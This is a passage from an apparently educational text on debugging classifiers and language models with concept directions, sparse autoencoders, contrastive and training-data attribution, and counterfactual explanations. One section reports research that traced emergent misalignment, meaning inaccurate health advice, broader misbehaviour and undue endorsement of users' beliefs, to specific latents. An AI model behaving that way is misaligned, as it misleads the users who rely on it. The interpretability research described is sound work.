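5. Report the share of arthritis images for which $S(x)$ is positive. This is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat with new random images, and reject the concept unless the scores differ significantly from 0.5. Kim and colleagues typically used 500 runs.

For example, a layer might have only two activations, which average (4, 5) for tagged images and (1, 1) for random ones. A simple alternative to fitting a classifier is to subtract the averages, which gives (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. The table shows $S$ for five arthritis images using this direction, and using (0.8, 0.6), which different random images could have given.

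| Image | Gradient of the arthritis logit | $S$ along (0.6, 0.8) | $S$ along (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| D | (−2, 2) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| E | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.8** | **0.4** |

The first direction gives a score of 0.8, which suggests that tags push the model towards arthritis. The second direction is only 16 degrees away, but the score falls to 0.4 because C and D change sign. The score counts signs regardless of size, so image C affects it as much as image A.

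A TCAV score measures sensitivity, meaning that the model would respond to more of the concept, even if none of the five images contains a tag. It does not measure how much the concept contributed to any prediction, so TCAV is not an attribution in the strict sense. The score is also ambiguous when computed from a single logit, so a margin is safer in step 4.

Kim and colleagues found that, in two standard image classifiers, red mattered for identifying fire engines and stripes for zebras. The concept "female" mattered for aprons, although neither model had a gender class. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered for dumbbells. When the researchers added captions to the training images, the concept scores also tracked the signal that the models used.

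The medical example is closer to everyday debugging. A model graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease. A doctor said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. Too much weight on the aneurysms could plausibly explain the errors, but the researchers did not change the model to see whether the errors went away.

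TCAV assumes that someone has already thought of the concept and that one direction in the chosen layer represents it. An accurate classifier in step 3 supports the second assumption, but it shows only that the layer contains information about the concept. The gradient in step 4 tests whether the model uses that information.

### How reliable are concept directions?

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found three problems with concept directions in tests on ImageNet and on Elements, a set of artificial images whose classes depend on known shapes, colours and textures.

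**A concept's measured influence can depend on the layer.** In one Elements model, linear classifiers could detect shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class when measured at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The researchers scored agreement between layers from 0 (evenly split) to 1 (all on the same side of the score for random concepts). The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ImageNet, but 23% of concept-class pairs in Elements and 14% in ImageNet scored 0.5 or less. With four layers, a score of 0.5 means that one layer's result is on the opposite side from the other three.

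**Related concepts have similar directions.** Nicolson and colleagues made a version of Elements in which triangles were the only red shapes. The directions for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" got a high score for the class "striped triangle", which does not depend on colour. They conclude that the score was misleading, because the model classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly and so probably did not use colour. That argument is weak if everything red in the test images is also a triangle, because a model that treats red as evidence of a triangle would make no mistakes either. Testing the model on red squares would show whether it uses colour this way.

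A spurious correlation links two concepts in the training data, so when an engineer is debugging one, the direction for one concept may partly represent the other. If most tagged X-rays show arthritis, the "tag" direction may partly represent arthritis, and it could then get a high score from a model that ignores tags. The engineer can reduce this risk by choosing tagged and untagged examples with the same diagnosis. For similar concepts, Kim and colleagues suggest training the classifier to separate them from each other, such as stripes from dots and meshes, instead of from random images.

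**Location can become part of the concept.** When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes only on one side, the resulting direction represented stripes on that side. Similarly, tag examples from one hospital could produce a direction for "tag in the top-left corner". The researchers also compared the scores for "stripes on the left" and "stripes on the right" to test whether a model's response depended on position.

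Concepts that raise suspicion may be easier to represent than medical ones. On photographs of skin lesions, linear classifiers reached 80–90% accuracy for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, but only 60–75% for the signs that doctors look for. Reaching 60–75% required negative examples that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. With random negatives, accuracy was 50–65%, where 50% is chance.

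The choice of random images also adds noise. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that an engineer could get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that the variance of the direction falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images, and confirm this on images, tables and text. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as $N$ grows. They attribute this, as in the small example, to images with $S$ close to zero, where the sign of $S$ can change however precisely one estimates the direction. *α-TCAV* (2026) also notes that stable directions need not give stable scores.

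If the engineer needs a stable score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random images into several modest sets and averaging the results, because the variance falls in proportion to the number of runs. If she needs a stable direction to edit the model, they recommend using one large set and the difference between averages. Neither method corrects for poorly chosen concept examples, which stay the same in every run. They cite earlier work in which different example sets for the same concept gave quite different directions.

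### Finding concepts without naming them first

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $a$ is the vector of activations at one layer, $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i$ measures how strongly that direction is active on this input. Training penalises both reconstruction error and active directions, so most of the $f_i$ are zero. Each direction with its activation is called a latent. The latents' meanings aren't chosen in advance, so a person or a language model names each one afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains an autoencoder on image features from CLIP. Because CLIP represents images and text in the same space, the method can name a latent by finding the word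 nearest to its direction.

To score a latent, consider what would happen if it were absent. Removing it changes the activations by $-f_i d_i$. If $m$ is the explained quantity, a linear approximation gives a change of $-f_i\,(\nabla_a m\cdot d_i)$, so the latent's score is

$$\phi_i \approx f_i\,(\nabla_a m\cdot d_i)$$

A latent's score is its activation times the gradient along its direction. If a latent has an activation of 3 and the margin rises by 0.5 per unit along its direction, its score is 1.5. An inactive latent scores zero, however steep the gradient. This is the main difference from TCAV, which uses only the gradient.

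One backward pass approximates the effect of removing each latent in a layer, whereas actually removing them one at a time takes a separate run for each. Like any plain gradient, the approximation can miss a latent whose effect has levelled off. Averaging the gradient over several steps, as integrated gradients do, largely solves this.

### Tracing misaligned answers to latents

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) debugged language models at OpenAI by looking for the latents that caused bad answers. One of the models had learned to give inaccurate health information during fine-tuning and then misbehaved on other topics too, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

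In earlier work, the OpenAI team compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning and selected the latents that changed most, because testing all of the roughly two million latents would have taken too much compute. They then steered a model with each selected latent, adding or subtracting its direction while the model wrote, and measured the effect on its behaviour. But fine-tuning can change a latent's activation without that latent causing the misbehaviour, so this selection could miss the most important latents. The approach also needs two closely related models to compare.

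The new method needs only the misaligned model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found prompts that sometimes led to a misaligned answer and sometimes to an acceptable one, and collected 35 pairs of answers. The explained quantity is the cross-entropy loss of an answer given its prompt. At token $t$ of the prompt, latent $i$ gets the score

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

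where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations $a_t$, and $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, which acts as the baseline. A positive score means that the latent made the answer more likely. The researchers averaged the scores over the prompt, subtracted the acceptable answer's score from the misaligned answer's, and averaged over all the pairs.

The subtraction effectively turns the loss into a margin, so the result is an attribution of the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations are the same and only the gradients differ. A latent that makes both answers more likely, perhaps because it represents their shared topic, largely cancels out.

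Many of the 100 latents with the largest differences had directions close to those of words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". The researchers checked the list by steering, which meant suppressing latents in the misaligned model and adding them to a separate, well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the answers. More latents from this list changed the amount of misbehaviour than from the 100 that the older method picked for having the largest activation changes, and their average effect was larger. Some of this advantage may come from using graded answers to select latents, which the older method did not do.

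The researchers repeated the study on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, using 148 pairs of answers. The same latent topped the list in both studies. It was most active on heated political argument, and steering with it made answers aggressive and extreme, so they called it the "provocative" latent. Steering also increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than for any other latent on either list. These figures show that strengthening the latent in a well-behaved model can cause both problems. The experiments that suppressed latents in the misaligned model are better evidence of what caused the original behaviour.

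Researchers still select latents by activation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares a misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, so that changes due only to the field cancel out. It then takes the 200 latents per field whose activation increases most and narrows them down by hand. This selection does not test whether the latents affect the output.

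*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that activations and outputs alone generally cannot show how changing an activation would affect the output. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the second is 0 in all the data. The formulas $a_1$ and $a_1 + 5a_2$ then fit the outputs equally well, but raising $a_2$ by 1 doesn't change the first and raises the second by 5. No statistic computed from the data can tell them apart, but the model's gradient can.

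In tests on four combinations of language model and autoencoder, the gradient correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of the cases where removal had any effect. Predictions from a linear model fitted to the activations were right in 17–35%. This is worse than guessing, probably in part because the linear model used only the last token and so predicted no change for latents that were active only on earlier ones. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the latent that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

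### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used latents to repair a classifier as well as explain it. They trained it to tell whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so nothing in the labels showed whether the classifier should learn profession or gender.

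They attributed the classifier's loss on this training data to latents throughout a small language model, Pythia-70M, and found 67 that mattered. For each one, they looked at the texts on which it was most active and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted language associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. The table shows the results on new biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

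| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Based on named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining on the same biased data, the edited classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data. The same approach did not work with individual neurons, because almost none had a meaning the researchers could recognise.

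The loss attribution could not identify the fault by itself. Gender lowered the loss on the training data, just as a hospital tag does, so the gender latents looked helpful. A person could recognise the fault from the concepts because it was obvious that gender should not matter. With an unfamiliar medical signal, people might not know which latents to remove. The evidence also comes from one task and a very small model.

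### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers that used a language model's latents with classifiers that used its raw activations on 113 tasks, such as detecting whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, the researchers used validation data to choose the best method, once with latents among the options and once without. They chose a method that used latents on 14 tasks, but including latents among the options slightly lowered average test performance. Latents did not help consistently when data were scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse than a simple logistic regression when labels were noisy.

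One of the tasks was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. A latent that did this fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82, responded mainly to punctuation. This led the researchers to a spurious correlation: the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They could have found this without the latent, because a logistic regression on the raw activations also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on ordinary text.

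Latents can also be narrower than their labels. One labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French. An engineer who removed it to stop a model from relying on living rooms would have fixed the problem only in English.

*Position* (2025) replies that such comparisons mostly test concepts that someone has already named, and that autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown ones. This distinction is fair, because logistic regression needs labels for the property, while an autoencoder can produce many candidates that nobody specified in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks measure usefulness only indirectly, and that even a perfect set of concepts might improve classification very little.

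A more basic objection is that the latents may not be the model's own concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. They found the common directions but missed the rare ones, which is a problem for debugging because a faulty signal may appear in only a small share of inputs.

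On real language models, the same researchers compared normal autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to random values:

| Test | Normal autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| How well a description predicts a latent's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification using a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

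So a convincing description of a latent is weak evidence that training found something special. But the comparison is less damning than "random" suggests. In one version that matched normal autoencoders on descriptions, training could move each direction until its cosine similarity to its random starting point fell to 0.8. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to some meaningful direction, which is high in a space with thousands of dimensions.

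Other work from 2026 is more favourable to autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, return to a benchmark on which autoencoders had steered language models poorly. They selected the latents that best matched the tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a steering strength for each one. The latents then performed almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but worse than prompting the model. This selection needs labelled examples of named concepts, so it gives up autoencoders' main advantage over TCAV. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes the training method and reports equal or better results on a test of removing spurious correlations. On unfamiliar data, classifiers that use the raw activations still do better.

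Latents are most useful when an engineer can use them to find a possible fault and confirm it by changing the model. If she can already name the concept and has examples of it, a linear classifier on the raw activations takes less compute and usually works at least as well.

### When is a concept worth its cost?

Testing a named concept takes a few dozen examples, plus enough runs and layers to check that the result is stable. Using an autoencoder takes much more work if nobody has published one for the model. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end chip to train an autoencoder for a single layer of a two-billion-parameter language model. Someone must then interpret the latents.

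For many questions, cheaper units are enough. If a table has a column for the suspected property, that column is already a concept. If all the tags are in the same corner, covering that corner is a more direct test than finding a direction for "tag". Concepts become worthwhile in cases like these:

- **The property has no location.** To test for background blur, for example, an engineer can make sharp and blurred copies of the same images and find the direction that separates them.
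- **The property moves or changes form.** Tags may appear in any corner, and gender may show in a biography through pronouns, names or the history of a women's college. A concept can bring these together under one score, if the model represents them in a similar way.
- **The question is about a class or a dataset.** A TCAV score covers all the arthritis images at once, and an engineer can average a latent's scores over thousands of prompts. For a single error, she could instead look for the concepts whose presence or absence would correct the prediction.

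A model may learn a harmful concept from many training examples rather than a few bad ones. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* combines concept directions with training-data attribution. In its experiments, removing the 10,000 images with the highest scores for a concept and retraining did not change where in the network the concept appeared, so each example seems to have only a small effect. An engineer who wants to stop a model from using hospital tags may therefore get further by breaking the link between tags and diagnoses across the whole dataset than by deleting the most influential tagged images.

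## What should you attribute when the model gets an example wrong?

A request to explain a mistake can mean four different things, and each calls for its own attribution. To compare them, take the healthy knee from earlier, which the classifier labels as arthritic with logits of 3 for arthritis, 1 for fracture and 0 for a healthy knee. Suppose that the X-ray has a hospital tag, and that each logit is a sum of contributions from three parts of the image:

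| Part of the image | Arthritis | Fracture | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the knee | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hospital tag | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Smooth joint surface | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Logit** | **3** | **1** | **0** |

The four questions then have these answers:

| Question | Explained quantity | Units | Answer for this knee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why arthritis and not healthy? | Margin of arthritis over healthy | Parts of the image | The tag adds 5 to the margin |
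| Which inputs made the prediction worse? | Loss | Parts of the image | The tag adds about 3.5 to the loss |
| Which training examples taught the mistake? | Loss | Training examples | Tagged X-rays of arthritic knees |
| Which property would have changed the answer? | Loss | Concepts | Less of the concept "hospital tag" |

All four point to the tag because the example has only one fault. They differ in what the engineer can do next and in how well researchers have tested them.

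### Why this class and not the right one?

With a blank image as the baseline, attributing the arthritis logit gives 2 each to the outline and the tag. But the outline raises every logit by 2, so it has no effect on the margin of arthritis over healthy. Attributing that margin gives 5 to the tag, −2 to the joint surface and 0 to the outline.

The same problem is worse in language models, which choose each token from tens of thousands. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution mostly highlights "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". When they asked why the model chose "barking" over "crying", "dog" stood out, and when they replaced "crying" with "walking" as the alternative, "stop" stood out.

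Their contrastive version of gradient × input gives the input token with embedding $x_i$ the score

$$S_i = \nabla_{x_i}\big(z_t - z_f\big)\cdot x_i$$

where $z_t$ is the model's output for the token it chose and $z_f$ its output for the alternative. They also made a contrastive version of erasure, which sets one token's embedding to zero and measures the change in the difference.

To test these scores, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". The pronoun must agree with "teenagers", so a good explanation should rank that deciding word highly. Overall, contrastive scores did this better than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. The improvement tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. The test assumes that the model follows the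 agreement rule, which is plausible for such simple sentences.

They then asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The model was right in half of the examples. The table shows how often the students guessed correctly.

| Explanation shown | All examples | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% |
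| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% |

Yin and Neubig report that contrastive explanations helped significantly more than ordinary ones, but the gain was only about 1.5 percentage points. The last column matters most for debugging. When the model was wrong, the students did about as well as chance, whichever explanation they saw.

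Later work also found smaller benefits than the "barking" example suggests. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive and ordinary explanations of text classifiers. With two classes, the two sets of scores had a correlation above 0.99, because each class has only one alternative. The researchers also asked people to mark the words in short biographies that showed which of five medical occupations someone had. People marked about eight words when asked why someone was a surgeon, and four when asked why they were a surgeon rather than a physician. Yet the models' contrastive and ordinary explanations matched people's choices about equally well. This tests whether explanations look reasonable to people, so a contrastive explanation could still be better at showing what the model used.

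For images, *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM heatmaps to compare two classes. Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) likewise argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that competition between classes makes heatmaps more focused.

The main difficulty with real language-model failures is finding the two tokens to compare. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 failures by small open models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks. Four language models proposed the earliest token at which each answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that would lead to a correct answer. They also required the model to favour the wrong token over the alternative by a margin of more than 1, so that the preference was clear.

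Only about a fifth of the failures met these conditions. The share was 41% for mathematics and 17% for the multi-step tasks, whose prompts averaged over 12,000 tokens. Looser conditions would have included more cases, but many wrong answers probably have no single token that clearly caused them. Even among the failures that met the conditions, Tan and colleagues found the attributions informative for only some.

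### Which inputs made the prediction worse?

The knee has a loss of 3.17. A blank image, for which all three logits are 0, has a loss of 1.10. The Shapley values of the loss divide the difference of 2.07 between the parts of the image:

| Part of the image | Margin score | Loss score |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of the knee | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital tag | 5 | 3.48 |
| Smooth joint surface | −2 | −1.41 |

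The tag made the prediction worse and the joint surface made it better, which is the same ranking as for the margin. When the mistakes in a batch have different wrong answers, an engineer who attributes the loss does not have to choose a competing class for each mistake, and she can average the scores as in the hospital study.

As before, a baseline that the model gets right explains the mistake better. If the baseline is the same knee without the tag, its loss is 0.24, and the tag receives the entire 2.93 difference in loss.

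Attributing either the margin or the loss gives no credit to something missing from both the image and the baseline. Suppose the classifier misses an arthritic knee because the image has no tag. The corner where the tag would be looks the same in a blank baseline, so it gets a score of zero. A baseline with a tag would reveal the problem, but the engineer would already have to suspect tags. The training data can help, because the classifier learned to expect a tag from it.

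### Which training examples taught the mistake?

The classic tool for this question is the influence function, which comes from statistics. It estimates how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more in training:

$$I_i = -\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L_i$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L_{\text{test}}$ for the loss on the test example and $L_i$ for the loss on training example $i$. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

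1. The training-loss gradient shows how example $i$ pushes on the weights.
2. The inverse Hessian converts this push into an actual movement. If the other training examples hold a weight firmly in place, it moves very little.
3. The test-loss gradient converts the movement of the weights into a change in the test loss.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, and $H$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, meaning the training loss curves ten times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. If the test gradient is (1, 1) and the training gradient is (1, −1), the influence is $-(0.1 - 1) = 0.9$. Counting the training example more heavily in the training loss would therefore raise the test loss.

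A neural network can have millions of weights or more, which makes its Hessian far too large to invert directly. A cheaper method ignores the Hessian and measures the angle between the two gradients:

$$S_i = \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}\cdot\nabla_\theta L_i}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L_i\rVert}$$

In the two-weight example this cosine similarity is 0, so it misses the harmful effect completely.

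The two scores have opposite sign conventions, which are easy to confuse. A negative cosine score means that a small training step on example $i$ would raise the test loss, so the example is harmful for this prediction. The influence formula above has a minus sign in front, so a positive influence score means the example is harmful.

The last layer of a classifier shows where a negative cosine comes from. Its gradient is the product of two things: the features $h$ that enter the layer, and the error $e$, which is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The cosine for that layer is therefore

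$$S_i = \cos(h_{\text{test}}, h_i)\times\cos(e_{\text{test}}, e_i)$$

For the healthy knee with a tag, the error is (0.84, 0.11, −0.96). We can treat the three parts of the image as features with a value of 1 if present and 0 if absent, and compare the knee with two training X-rays:

| Training X-ray | Similarity of features | Similarity of errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritic knee with a tag | 0.82 | −0.44 | −0.36 |
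| Healthy knee without a tag | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Each training X-ray shares two of the three features with the test image, so the errors determine the sign of its score. A negative score usually means that the model treats two images as similar but their labels push its prediction in different directions. The harmful image may be mislabeled, so its label is worth checking. Here both labels are correct, so adding tagged X-rays of healthy knees would be a better remedy than deleting the tagged X-ray.

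Bacha and George tried both methods on photographs. Influence functions often returned outliers and high-loss images, which tend to rank highest for many different test images. Cosine similarity returned images that looked like the test image, which is one reason they preferred it. This resemblance makes the results easier to interpret, but it does not show that those images had the most effect on the model.

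### How accurate are these estimates?

To check an estimate directly, one can remove some training examples, retrain the model and see how the test loss changes. Estimates for neural networks have usually done poorly on this test. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, showed that much of the error came from approximating the influence function rather than from the influence function itself. Their method computes it exactly:

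1. Give each training example a weight of 1, and fix the order of the examples and all other random choices.
2. Train the model and store enough information to reconstruct its state at every step.
3. Start from the final test loss and work backwards through the training run. At each step, calculate how the weight of each example affected the outcome.
4. Add up these effects to get a score for each example. To predict what happens without a group of examples, subtract their scores from the test loss.

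The MAGIC paper compared its predictions with the true losses of models retrained without a random 1% of the data. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss well, whereas the earlier methods' predictions were often on completely the wrong scale.

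Part of the gap may come from how Ilyas and Engstrom set up the test. Training the same model twice with different random choices gives two somewhat different models, and earlier methods are designed to predict the average. MAGIC predicts what would have happened in one particular run, which is what an engineer with one faulty model wants to know. An engineer who plans to retrain with new random choices would need to average the scores over several runs.

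MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data are removed, because the influence function is a linear approximation. It is therefore less reliable for predicting the effect of deleting, for example, a fifth of the dataset. MAGIC also requires training in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, so engineers sometimes have to modify standard training.

For each test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so the total grows in proportion to the number of mistakes an engineer wants to explain. A single CIFAR-10 image took about 15 minutes on one chip. The earlier methods took 20 to 100 times as long as training, but that time hardly grows with more test images. The engineer could use cosine similarity to look through many mistakes, then MAGIC for the few that matter most.

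### Which part of a training image taught the mistake?

A list of harmful training images still leaves the engineer to guess what they have in common with the test image. Bacha and George therefore attribute the training-data score itself to the pixels of the training image. They call this training feature attribution. The explained quantity is the cosine score $S_i$, and the saliency map is its gradient with respect to the training image $x_i$:

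$$\nabla_{x_i} S_i$$

To reduce noise, they average the map over about 50 copies of the training image with random noise added.

They illustrate the idea with a linear model that has to learn $y = x_1 + x_2$ from training examples in which $x_2$ is zero in all but one. If the exception is (0, 2) and the penalty on large weights is 1, the model predicts 0.8 for the test input (0, 1). Training-data attribution correctly attributes this prediction entirely to the exceptional example, and training feature attribution narrows it down to that example's second feature.

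They tested the maps on real images with one extra training step instead of full retraining. They chose 50 test images from CIFAR-10 and, for each, the 20 most helpful images from a set the model had not trained on. They kept only some of the pixels in each helpful image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average value and trained the model on the result for one step. The table shows the average change in test loss, and lower is better.

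| Pixels kept | Highest-scoring pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highest-scoring pixels helped more than random ones, although the difference at 70% could be due to chance. The complete image helped more than any selection of pixels. Either the low-scoring pixels also help the model, or the filled-in areas do some harm, as they do in ordinary heatmaps. The test covers only helpful images, but an engineer debugging a mistake often looks at harmful ones.

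Bacha and George then used the method on two kinds of mistake. In the first, a classifier labelled a sheep as a dog. One of the two most harmful training images showed a dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep. The other showed a dog and a sheep together, and the map highlighted the dog. These images plausibly explain the mistake, but this is a single example, and Bacha and George did not retrain the model without them.

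The second case shows what training data can add. The researchers trained a model to distinguish sheep from cows, using training images in which every sheep picture had a red square in the corner. The test images had no square, and the model often labelled sheep as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep because the image had no square to highlight. The training images that most influenced the prediction were of sheep with red squares, and their Grad-CAM maps highlighted the square.

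In a follow-up experiment on three CIFAR-10 classes, the researchers added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog training images, in 17 steps, and trained a model at each step. They then put the same patch on test images of ships. As the patch became more common among the dogs, the models misclassified more of these ships as dogs. For five misclassified ships per model, the researchers took the ten most harmful training images and measured what share of the top 10% of pixels in their maps fell inside the patch. That share also rose, so the maps tracked how much the model relied on the patch. But the patch was always in the same corner, and a natural cue that moves or changes shape might be harder to recognise.

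### Which property would have changed the answer?

Sometimes the engineer wants to know what would have to be different for the model to get the image right. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) answers this question in terms of concepts. The approach resembles likelihood compensation, which looks for a small change to the columns of a table that would make the observed value likely.

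They start with a bank of concept directions, such as "stripes", "snow" and "blurriness", which they learn from about 100 images with each concept and 100 without. Let $b(x)$ be the activations of the misclassified image at a late layer, $t$ the rest of the network, $y$ the correct class and $c_i$ the direction for concept $i$. The method finds the amounts $w_i$ that minimise

$$L\Big(y,\; t\big(b(x) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i c_i\big)\Big) + \alpha\lVert w\rVert_1 + \beta\lVert w\rVert_2$$

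The first term is the loss after the change. As in likelihood compensation, the penalties keep the changes small and few. A positive $w_i$ means that adding the concept would help, and a negative one means that removing it would. The method cannot add a concept that is already in the image, remove one that is absent, or go beyond the range seen in the examples.

For the healthy knee, removing a fraction $w$ of the tag lowers the arthritis logit by $2w$ and raises the healthy logit by $3w$. The margin of arthritis over healthy becomes $3 - 5w$, so the answer changes once more than 60% of the tag is removed. Making the joint surface two and a half times as smooth would also bring the margin to zero, but the limits rule this out because the surface is already smooth.

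In Abid and colleagues' main example, a model misclassified a zebra as an African hunting dog. The method's suggested correction was to add stripes and remove polka dots. To check such answers, they trained 20 animal classifiers, each with one planted spurious correlation. In one, all the training images of dogs had snow. They then used the method to explain 50 of each model's mistakes on images without the planted concept, such as dogs on grass. The table shows how often the planted concept ranked in the top three.

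| Method | Planted concept in the top three |
|---|---|
| All concepts together | 95% |
| One concept at a time | 91% |
| An earlier counterfactual method (CoCoX) | 73% |
| All concepts together, on models without the planted correlation | 4% |
| Random choice | 2% |

The fourth row is the most important check because it shows that the method did not simply name whatever was missing from the picture. Testing concepts one at a time did almost as well and is easier to implement. But the bank contained all the planted concepts. When the researchers left one out, the method could only suggest related ones.

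They also applied the method to medical images. A classifier of 114 skin conditions was trained on 259 images of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin but only 24 on dark skin. For 23 of 24 mistakes on dark skin, the method ranked "dark skin type" among the top three concepts to remove. A chest X-ray model trained only on frontal views made mistakes on side views, and "lateral view" was the top concept to remove in all 150 mistakes they examined. These results fit known gaps in the training data. However, the researchers did not report whether the same concepts scored as highly on images that the models got right, which would help to show whether the concepts caused the mistakes.

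More recent methods explain a prediction in words. In one example from *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), a model mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Other methods gave phrases such as "bird in motion", which could apply to almost any bird. The paper's method gave "wetland habitat", and most of the herons in the training images were in wetlands. An engineer could test this explanation by placing the same jay on a different background.

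### Do explanations help people understand mistakes?

An accurate attribution may not help the person who reads it. Two studies from 2020 made researchers much more cautious about assuming that it will.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, created faulty image classifiers and checked whether heatmaps revealed the faults. They tested around 15 methods on four kinds of bug:

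| Bug | How they created it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Put all birds in front of sky and all dogs in front of bamboo | They highlighted the background |
| Wrong training labels | Swapped 10% of the labels | They looked much the same whether an image's label was right or wrong |
| Damaged model | Replaced learned weights with random ones | Some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, barely changed |
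| Unfamiliar input | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other images | They often looked normal, although the ranking of pixels was very different |

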